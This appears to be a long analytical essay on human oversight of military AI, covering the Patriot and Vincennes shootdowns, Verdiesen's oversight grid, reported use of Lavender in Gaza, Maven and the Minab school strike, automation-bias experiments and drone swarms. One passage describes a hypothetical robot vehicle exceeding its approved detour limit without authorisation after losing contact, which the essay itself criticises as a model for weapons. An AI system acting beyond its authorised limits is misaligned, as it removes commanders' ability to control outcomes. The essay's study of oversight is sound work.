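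*Machine Failing* (2024) traces both accidents further back, to the way armed forces buy systems and develop software. It also discusses the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley similarly observes that the Pentagon leaves most serious testing until a system is nearly finished, when a design that confuses its operators has become expensive to change.

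Training and doctrine explain only part of the accident, because they were much the same for all American Patriot crews, and very few of those crews shot down a friendly aircraft during the war. Those conditions made an accident likely somewhere, and the broken transponder and missing communications equipment help to explain why it happened to that Tornado. A commander could have improved the training beforehand without being able to predict that the transponder would fail.

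The Army changed its training after 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen the training substantially, that crews still moved on before becoming proficient, and that similar errors occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. If he is right, replacing the people at the consoles did not remove the problem.

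## A framework for human oversight of the whole weapon system

Investigators traced the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to people and organisations as well as machines, but only after the accidents. Working with the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, Ilse Verdiesen developed a framework that can be used to look for such weaknesses in advance. It is the core of her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which she wrote at Delft University of Technology with support from the Royal Netherlands Army.

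### Three layers and three phases

The framework is a grid with three rows, one for each layer of oversight, and three columns, for the time before, during and after deployment. The bottom row, the technical layer, concerns the weapon itself: whether people can give it the right instructions, whether it corrects its own errors, and whether anyone can reconstruct afterwards what it did. The middle row, the socio-technical layer, concerns the people who work with the weapon. They have to know its limits before they use it, understand what it is doing while it operates, and be able to account for the result. The top row, the governance layer, contains the institutions that set limits and call people to account, such as parliaments, alliances and courts.

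"Control" means something different in each row. To an engineer, a thermostat controls a room's temperature by comparing it with a target and switching the heating on or off. Inside an organisation, a superior controls a subordinate through orders, rules and sanctions. An institution controls an army by supervising it. Verdiesen prefers the term "human oversight" to "meaningful human control" partly because "control" has these different meanings.

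Her framework uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, that can question them, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Accountability can fail in any row of the framework. Suppose a munition hits a bus. If the munition kept no record of its flight, nobody can explain the strike. If there is a record but the operator cannot interpret it, the operator cannot give a proper account, although an engineer might. If the operator could explain everything but no prosecutor, court or parliament asks, the failure lies in governance.

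### One mission in nine cells

Verdiesen and her colleagues tested the grid on the control instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use. The table applies them to a hypothetical mission in which a Dutch pilot uses a satellite-guided bomb to attack an enemy radar parked in a valley, where it is guiding missiles against relief flights.

| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A United Nations mandate allows the force to protect relief flights | Commanders and their staff run the targeting process, choosing the target, the weapon and the time | The government reports to parliament on the mission, including how often the force used weapons |
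| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement and orders set out what the pilot may attack, and where | A forward air controller, who directs air strikes, clears the pilot to release the bomb | The unit files a report, which the military police pass to the public prosecutor |
| Technical | The crew loads the coordinates and sets how freely the weapon may be used | The bomb compares its position with the coordinates and corrects its course | Analysts assess whether the bomb destroyed the radar and what else it damaged |

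The cells depend on one another. The unit's report draws on the damage assessment, and the review for parliament should draw on such reports. The lessons from that review should then shape the next mandate, but often they don't, because the United Nations or NATO writes the mandate while a national government carries out the review. Lessons are easier to apply in the lower rows, since the armed forces can change their own rules and procedures.

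### What changes when the weapon chooses the target

If the force sends a munition like the Harpy instead, the first and last columns change little. The crew loads radar frequencies and a search area rather than coordinates, and analysts still inspect the damage. The bottom cell of the middle column is also full, because the munition compares signals with the loaded frequencies and steers towards a match.

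The cell at the centre of the grid is now empty. The forward air controller cannot clear an attack on a radar nobody has found yet, or stop the munition once it finds one. Verdiesen calls this "executive autonomy", a term from the cognitive scientists Castelfranchi and Falcone. They treat autonomy as a three-part relation in which x is autonomous about μ with respect to y. Here x is the munition, μ is the choice of radar, and y is the crew. The munition has no autonomy about the purpose of the mission, which people have set.

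She finds a second gap in the cell above, because no independent institution monitors the weapon while it is in use. The case that autonomy causes this gap is weaker. No outside body monitors a piloted air strike either, yet in the framework the military's own targeting process fills that cell for conventional weapons. The lack of independent monitoring may be a real problem, but it existed before weapons could choose their targets.

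The central cell is emptier for some weapons than for others. Verdiesen adopts a Dutch definition that covers only weapons nobody can stop after launch, so the cell is empty by definition for those weapons. A Phalanx crew can override its gun, so the cell is not empty for that weapon, though it may contain very little when a missile is seconds away.

Verdiesen's remedy is a "glass box" around the weapon. People translate an abstract value into checkable requirements, then compare the weapon's observable behaviour with them. For example, "protect civilians" might become "stay at least 500 metres from the hospital", which an analyst can check against a flight log. She simulated the idea with one process for planning a mission and another for evaluating it afterwards. The two processes could improve the next mission, but neither lets anybody intervene while the weapon is searching.

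### Why look beyond the operator

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, reached a similarly broad view by studying how armed forces choose targets. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that any analysis of human control should start from this process. In NATO's version, a commander sets objectives, staff identify and study possible targets, and specialists compare the means of attacking them. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result.

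ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) gives the example of an F-16 sent to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Planners chose the compound in advance, but the situation there can change before the aircraft arrives, so the crew still has to work through the steps from "find" to "assess" during the mission. The bombs steer to coordinates, and a pilot can release them without seeing the building. The pilot is in the loop, but most of what she knows about the people inside comes from analysts and planners. Examining only the pilot and the bomb would therefore overstate the pilot's control and miss the control that analysts and planners exercise.

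In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) writes of "meaningful human control" that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She concludes that the phrase is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. NATO's glossary, which counts personnel as part of a weapon system, fits her approach better than a definition limited to the machine.

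Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber go further and treat autonomy as an effect of how people and machines are configured, rather than a property that a machine acquires as technology advances. The Harpy, for example, selects its own targets because of how its makers designed it and how its users launch it, not because its seeker is unusually advanced. In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), Suchman and Weber say they want to strengthen the case against automating weapons. If autonomy results from decisions about design and use, states can decide differently. This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable, but it does not show that choosing them would be wrong.

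Regan treats military AI as a socio-technical system for a more practical reason. He wants to find where a change would help, because altering one part in isolation can make matters worse elsewhere, as the Patriot batteries' standby procedure did. He also points out that people in different roles need different explanations of the same software, since an engineer needs to know how it works and a commander needs to know when to use it. Discussing the Vincennes, he adds that a systems engineer had proposed showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the design left this out. In Verdiesen's grid, the decision to omit it belongs in the first column, although its effect appeared in the second.

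### Limits on the weapon, the place and the time

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) begin their analysis with the individual attack. They identify the central problem as unpredictability, meaning that the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. They recommend combining three kinds of control measure.

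The first kind of control limits the weapon. In the radar mission, the crew could load only frequencies that civilian radars never use, restrict the search to ten square kilometres and half an hour, and set the munition to destroy itself if it finds no target. The second kind controls the surroundings. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships to leave it, but a force would struggle to clear civilians from an inhabited valley. The third kind keeps people involved during the attack, for example through a data link that lets an operator watch the munition and call it off.

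One kind of measure can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, if the enemy is likely to jam the data link, the crew should set a narrower target list and a shorter flight. At a workshop in 2019, experts tested fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination of measures was likely to suit them all. For weapons that target people, Boulanin and colleagues think some human involvement during the attack is probably always necessary, because a soldier may surrender at any moment. They accept that a weapon aimed at objects might not need supervision in a few tightly controlled settings.

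They also consider how many supervisors a weapon needs, citing a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer.

One drone with one payload needs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 people, and four such drones need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Errors go unnoticed when there are too few people, while having too many makes coordination inefficient and exposes more of them to danger.

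This approach overlaps a good deal with Verdiesen's grid but differs in emphasis. The grid gives the same space to every phase. Boulanin and colleagues criticise international discussions for treating the phases as equally important. They would first establish what a user needs in a particular attack, then work back to what designers, testers and trainers must provide.

### From control to command

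Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that "control" is the wrong aim for increasingly autonomous machines. Constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy. They propose treating machines more like subordinates under "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to others. Accountability would rest on the rules and structure of the whole military unit, rather than on one operator's ability to intervene.

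In their fictional example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and instructs the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway round.

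If the journey takes an hour, the limit is 3 minutes and the detour takes 4 minutes and 12 seconds. Few people would object to a machine exceeding its limit by 72 seconds to save a life. The example is much less reassuring as a model for weapons, because a munition that loses contact and attacks just outside its permitted area may kill people the commander meant to protect, and her approval afterwards cannot undo that. The US Senate bill on lethal operations takes the opposite approach to weapons that lose communications.

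Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not carry over to machines, because a vehicle cannot trust its commander. They think the commander's confidence in the vehicle may be enough if the machine is reliable and people keep oversight. But mission command also depends on a human lieutenant being able to recognise when following an ambiguous order would be a crime, and on being able to punish him if he follows it anyway. A machine can at best be programmed to approximate that recognition, and it cannot be punished.

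Hepworth and colleagues' criticism of human control is also somewhat unfair. They say it assumes micro-management, but their definition requires only that a person can understand what the machine is doing and intervene. The limits on target, area and time that Boulanin and colleagues recommend work without a radio link, and a commander who sets them is already doing much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command.

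### Whether anybody remains answerable

Spreading control over many people may leave nobody accountable for the result. Suppose the munition in the valley destroys a civilian airport's radar and kills two technicians. An intelligence officer had supplied a frequency list that was two months out of date. A planner had drawn the search area on a map that did not show the airport's new radar. The commander had relied on both. Each made a small, understandable mistake, and none of them seems to deserve the blame for two deaths.

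Regan replies that no single person could have guaranteed control over the whole system, so looking for one person who bears full accountability is a mistake. The officer, the planner and the commander can each answer for their own part. Bovens's definition supports this, because people can be required to explain their conduct without being presumed to have done wrong. An inquiry could question all three, establish how their mistakes combined, and correct the procedure for updating lists and maps.

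This reply works better for preventing accidents than for doing justice after them. If each person's share of the fault is too small to punish, an army can cause serious harm through carelessness without anyone facing consequences. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, therefore insist that a human must remain an "accountability attractor", someone who can be held responsible. Boulanin and colleagues likewise warn that dividing roles among several users should strengthen control rather than weaken it.

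An army could meet both concerns by naming a person for each cell of the grid and making one commander responsible for how the cells fit together. That commander would need the authority to refuse a launch when the frequency list is out of date or the map is incomplete. Without that authority, she would just be a convenient person to punish. Hawley makes a similar complaint about the reprimand recommended for the Patriot tactical director.

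### Whether earlier decisions are enough

Even if everyone answers for their own part, they may all have acted too early to oversee the weapon's use. Boulanin and colleagues hold that human involvement in earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control measures at the point of use. The law requires attackers to verify their targets, and a programmer cannot verify a radar that will not be deployed until next year.

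Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, is more permissive. He concludes that in many situations armed forces may lawfully use weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that the forces follow steps like NATO's and that people decide when and how to use the weapon under the conditions at the time. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* also stresses the commander's decision to use the weapon, and argues that requiring an operator to authorise each attack would lose much of the benefit of autonomy.

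The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because part of their dispute is about when an attack begins. On one interpretation, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, when there may be no person exercising judgement. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when a person activates the weapon, since from then on anything in the area that matches the target description is in danger. If they are right, the commander who launches the munition is making a judgement about the attack itself, and her assumptions have to stay true until the munition strikes.

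How long they stay true depends on the place. Suppose the chance that civilians will move close to the radar is 5 per cent in any given hour (an invented figure). The chance is then about 2.5 per cent over half an hour and 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, over six hours. A careful decision at launch might be enough for the short flight, but for the long one somebody would have to keep watching the valley and be able to stop the munition. Roorda's argument is therefore much stronger for a brief attack on a warship in empty waters than for a long search over land where people live.

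### Whether every weapon becomes human-controlled

If the system includes everyone behind a weapon, no weapon seems to be autonomous. Hepworth and colleagues come close to this view when they write that "a chain of responsibility is always present", and they conclude that worries about an accountability gap are misplaced. But it may be that none of the people who made decisions in that chain could foresee or prevent what the weapon did.

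Verdiesen's grid largely avoids the problem because it shows what people can do in each layer and phase, rather than whether there are people somewhere in the system. An army may have approved a land mine, trained the soldiers who laid it and recorded its position, but ten years later nobody is supervising it, however many entries there are in the first column. The wider view also leaves the narrower definitions unchanged, so a Harpy can still be an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

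A full grid is weak evidence of good oversight. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had some form of oversight in nearly every cell, including a crew in the central one, but that crew had little information for checking the machine other than the machine's own output.

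## Target lists made by software and approved by people

Lavender is software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as possible targets for bombing. It did not fire weapons, and officers approved the strikes, so under the American definition it was a decision-support system rather than part of an autonomous weapon. But some of those officers described their approval as a formality. If they were right, their judgement added very little to the software's output, even though they were formally in the loop.

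### What Lavender reportedly did

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used such software during the war. They told him that Israel had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes. For each commander, officers had to prove that he belonged to an armed group and find out where he lived, how he communicated, and when he was at home. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the policy of bombing people at home to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Officers could investigate a few dozen commanders by hand, but not tens of thousands of junior fighters.

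Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then looked for them in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists characteristics that a machine of this type could use, such as frequently changing phones or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target, and the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names at its peak. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", tracked these people and alerted an officer when they entered their homes.

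About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that 90% of the people were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. For junior suspects, the only check on identity was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human" apart from stamping his approval.

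Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike would kill. According to two of the sources, the army had decided in advance to permit up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. Because people set that limit, the software's errors explain only part of the civilian deaths that the officers described.

### The military's reply

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024) prints the military's reply in full. The military says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters whom the army may attack. It denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It says that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

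The reply is most convincing about what the rules require, but rules are weak evidence of what officers did under pressure. The denial about prediction is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. In a recording that Abraham obtained, the speaker described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

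The officers' account has its own weaknesses. In *The New Yorker*'s *Inside Israel's Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), Abraham explains that most of his sources spoke to him because they objected to what the army had asked them to do. Officers who were content with the system may have described it differently. The figure of 20 seconds, often repeated in later coverage, seems to come from B. alone. Israel's military censor vetted the article, as the law requires, but for secrets rather than accuracy. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, notes that *Fortune* could not verify the accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says nobody can fully do so without access to the military's systems.

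Practice probably varied. Some junior officers told Abraham that they were so outraged by the minimal check that they did more than it required. Some officers could therefore have followed the army's rules while others worked as B. described, or practice could have differed between weeks of the war.

### What an error rate of 10% means

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. That figure is uncertain because the 10% comes from a hand-checked sample. If, for example, the sample contained 300 names, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

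The error rate also depends on the threshold rating that officers chose. B. said that on days with too few targets they attacked people with lower ratings, and that the list then filled with police officers and civil defence workers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 people have high ratings and 10% of them are wrongly marked. Lowering the threshold adds another 10,000, of whom 30% are wrongly marked. The longer list has 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 errors among 20,000 names, or 20%. A sample taken before the change would still give a rate of 10%, which is too low for the longer list.

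A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the software's training data. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) found more broadly that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

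### How a dependent reviewer changes the result

Like the Patriot crews, an officer whose judgement is not functionally independent of the software may repeat its errors. Suppose 10% of a program's recommendations are wrong, and an independent reviewer misses 20% of those. Then 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of all recommendations are both wrong and approved. If seeing the program's output first raises the reviewer's miss rate to 80%, the figure becomes 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%, four times as high, although the program's own error rate has not changed.

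The table applies these rates to 1,000 recommendations and assumes that the reviewer approves all 900 correct ones. Its last row describes an officer who checks only whether the target is a man, and assumes that a quarter of the people marked in error are women. All the numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | Errors missed | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the software | 20 of 100 | 20 | 920 |
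| Influenced by its output | 80 of 100 | 80 | 980 |
| Checks only the target's sex | 75 of 100 | 75 | 975 |

The officer in the last row approves every man marked in error, even if the officer is alert, sceptical and free of bias towards machines. Listening to a voice provides evidence separate from Lavender's rating, but that evidence cannot show that a man is a civilian. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a fighter had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and this check cannot catch those mistakes. If his account is right, the officers' dependence on Lavender came mainly from the army's procedure, and telling them to trust the software less would not have removed it.

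An outsider who knew only that officers approved nearly every recommendation could not tell whether the software was good or the review was poor. A perfect reviewer would approve 900 of the 1,000 recommendations, and the influenced reviewer approves 980.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists can test whether seeing a machine's answer makes people miss more of its errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

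*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a decision closer to the one Lavender's users faced. Volunteers had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, even though they had already formed their own judgement, and their accuracy fell substantially.

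People may also follow a machine when better evidence is in front of them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events it did not report, and followed some of its wrong recommendations even though fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

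None of these experiments measures how often an officer would wrongly approve a strike. The volunteers were not trained targeting staff, nobody died if they were wrong, and no commander was demanding more targets. Real consequences might make officers more careful, but pressure might make them less careful. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites research that people defer more to automated systems under stress. The volunteers also answered only a short series of questions, whereas B. had been told that the software was usually right and reviewed dozens of names a day. The experiments make a rise in the miss rate plausible, but the 80% in the calculation above is still an assumption.

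### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used Maven, Palantir's targeting and planning program, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

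Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, has publicly confirmed that they used AI. According to DefenseScoop, he said that it could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but he named no system. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, RTÉ reports. The Washington Post, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that Maven itself suggested, located and ranked hundreds of targets. Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as one part of a much larger targeting system.

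On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon had not released the investigation's report when the article appeared in September.

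The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but before this campaign they did much of the work in several minutes.

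The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing in this account shows that AI independently chose to attack a school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The program may have worked as designed while everyone who relied on it was misled about the site.

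A reviewer could have made the same mistake without automation bias. If she had looked up the site in the main database without seeing Maven's recommendation, she would have found the same wrong entry. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared recent satellite photographs with older ones.

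American targeting traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Suppose each group misses 80% of wrong targets. If their errors were independent, all six would miss a given wrong target about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), so together they would catch roughly three in four. If all six rely on the same database entry, the chance that they all miss an error in it could stay close to 80%. The number of people who approve a target therefore matters much less than whether any of them can identify it independently.

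Accounts differ on whether anybody received a warning. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, though it was unclear why. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if different staff used different programs, with some relying on a check that may not have existed and others overriding one that would have helped.

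### Does approval by a person settle the classification?

The wording of the definition of autonomous weapons supports those who exclude such tools, as Regan does in his article for the Lieber Institute, because the approving officer selects the target. She can also stop, ask for the evidence and refuse, which a Harpy's crew cannot do after launch. The Israeli officers who checked more than their orders required seem to have used this power.

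The opposing argument is that a human in the loop can be, in Bode's word, "ornamental", giving a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision. Abraham's sources said the army treated Lavender's output almost as if it were a human decision. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. A list of 1,200 named people is arguably a "specific group of targets", so an officer who approved them all at once, without investigating any of them, could meet the American definition of target selection.

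This is a good objection to treating human approval as proof of control, but a weaker reason to call Lavender an autonomous weapon. The army could have made the software much less decisive without changing the code, by ordering officers to examine the evidence. No order to the crew can give them control over a basic Harpy in flight. Calling both "autonomous" would hide that difference and make the classification depend on how carefully an officer worked on a given day.

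The classification affects regulation, however. Regan notes that the Geneva talks have covered only autonomous weapons, although he expects other uses of military AI to pose greater risks over the next several years. He lists decisions that people make before any officer sees a name and that a rule about the final approval would miss. These include which characteristics count as evidence against a person, what rating makes suspicion sufficient, and whether conditions have changed since the software was trained.

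### What might make reviewers more independent

The simplest change is to give reviewers more time. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working ten hours a day could complete in about 19 days. The short reviews were therefore partly a staffing choice. One of Abraham's sources defended that choice, saying that junior fighters were not worth an officer's time. But extra time helps only if officers have other information to check. The database entry for the school in Minab was wrong, and studying that entry for another hour would not have saved the school.

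Separate evidence would have helped there, because the analyst's note from 2019 and the satellite images both contradicted the entry. Connecting the two databases is an obvious remedy, but the flight experiment showed that people can follow the machine even with reliable evidence in front of them. One response is to make people reach a conclusion before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, although participants disliked the most effective ones.

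Holbrook's volunteers also decided first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. An army could guard against this by recording the officer's first answer and sending every disagreement between the officer and the software to someone else, so that the officer could not change it unnoticed. This seems sensible, but neither experiment tested it.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a target and a reason to use it. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to produce more targets, which encourages approval. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that participants relied less on a faulty aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. That supports judging officers on their errors rather than on the number of targets they produce, though this evidence also comes from a laboratory. Warnings should also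 be able to stop a strike. If CNN's sources are right about the ignored alerts, a program that blocked the strike until somebody had checked the site again might have prevented it.

The Pentagon had specialists whose work included mapping civilians around a target and proposing less dangerous ways to attack it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that cuts had reduced the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the school. These reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the error, because the specialist would have had to look beyond the main database.

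Palantir has since added a function that reviews the intelligence again and flags inconsistencies. According to an unnamed person familiar with the work, it has caught some anomalies. The function could provide an independent check if it compares a database entry with recent images, but if it reviews only the entry, it can repeat the same error, as machines that share data often do.

An army could measure how independent its reviewers are by secretly adding known false targets to their lists, with safeguards to prevent attacks on them. Airports similarly test X-ray screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons. If officers approved 80 of 100 false targets, their miss rate would be 80%. Their commander could then change the time, evidence or instructions they are given and repeat the test.

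## Drone swarms and whether their parts stay independent

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide a task among themselves, so that one person can direct many of them. Each drone can usually fly without the others, but its target may depend on messages from them, much as an officer's approval may depend on the recommendation she has just read. American field exercises and Ukrainian combat software show how much the drones in a swarm depend on each other.

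### One operator and 174 vehicles

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) to find out whether one person could command up to 250 small drones and ground robots in a town. Between 2018 and 2021, two teams tested their swarms on military training ranges. Printed tags stood for doors, explosives and enemy fighters, and a drone that a hostile tag "neutralised" had to fly back to its launch area.

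One person controlled a swarm of 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots at the last exercise, in November 2021, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, who wrote the paper, built the swarm at the arms company Northrop Grumman. The operator worked in a team that also included a commander who set the plan, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition, and a field crew who recovered them.

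The operator drew a command on a map, for example to scan an area from above. Software split the command into jobs and broadcast them. Each drone replied with a "bid", a number it calculated from its distance to the job, its battery charge and its condition. A central program compared the bids and assigned the jobs, and each drone then planned its own route. The drones continually broadcast their position, battery level and current job, and reported every tag they recognised to all the others. The operator could use a separate emergency channel to order every aircraft to land.

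The other team, CCAST, assigned jobs through a dispatcher program instead of bids (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). The program gave each job to the nearest suitable vehicle, unless the human commander had named one, and passed each vehicle's position to the others. The vehicles planned their own routes with an algorithm that included a random element, so they tended to find different paths.

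### Three drones over a Russian position

The Ukrainian case involves real bombs and far fewer drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* summarises a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that three drones running software from the company Swarmer approached Russian positions in the dark and determined for themselves when to strike. One drone scouts and maps a route for two bombers, and the software selects which bomber attacks and when. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, adds that the group can adjust if a drone's battery runs low.

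Accounts differ on who finds the target. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, reports that the operator gives the drones a zone to search and a command to engage an enemy position when it is spotted. In *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Straits Times reprint from The Economist, the operator uses the scout to find the target. According to *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, an article by the news agency AFP carried in The Standard, either pilots take over once the drones reach an area, or operators select targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that people should decide what counts as a valid target.

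Under the American definition, the swarm is semi-autonomous if a person identifies the position, regardless of how the bombers divide the work. If the software identifies the position, the swarm selects its own targets.

It is also unclear how common such attacks are. The Wall Street Journal's analysts called them the first known routine use of swarms in combat, and SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* cites a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times in a year. But in 2026 the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre told AFP that swarms were still in a testing phase. Both accounts may be right if Ukraine regularly uses groups of three but not larger groups.

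### Being able to work alone

The systems engineer Mark Maier, in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), reserved the term "system of systems" for systems whose members have two kinds of independence. Operational independence means that each member could still do something useful if the system were taken apart. Managerial independence means that the members actually run separately, for their own purposes.

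An OFFSET drone had considerable operational independence, since it could fly to a building and photograph a wall without any other drone. It had no managerial independence, because one team ran the whole swarm. The programme came closest to a system of systems when the two teams flew their swarms over the same mock town and shared their vehicles' positions. Brown and Adams later had difficulty telling the teams' vehicles apart in the logs, which nobody had adapted for a joint flight. Investigators of a wrongful strike by two allied swarms could face the same problem.

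Operational independence concerns what a drone could do by itself, not whether its actions in the group depend on what the other drones do. An engineer could test for that dependence by changing one message the drone receives from another drone, keeping everything it senses about its surroundings the same, and checking whether it acts differently.

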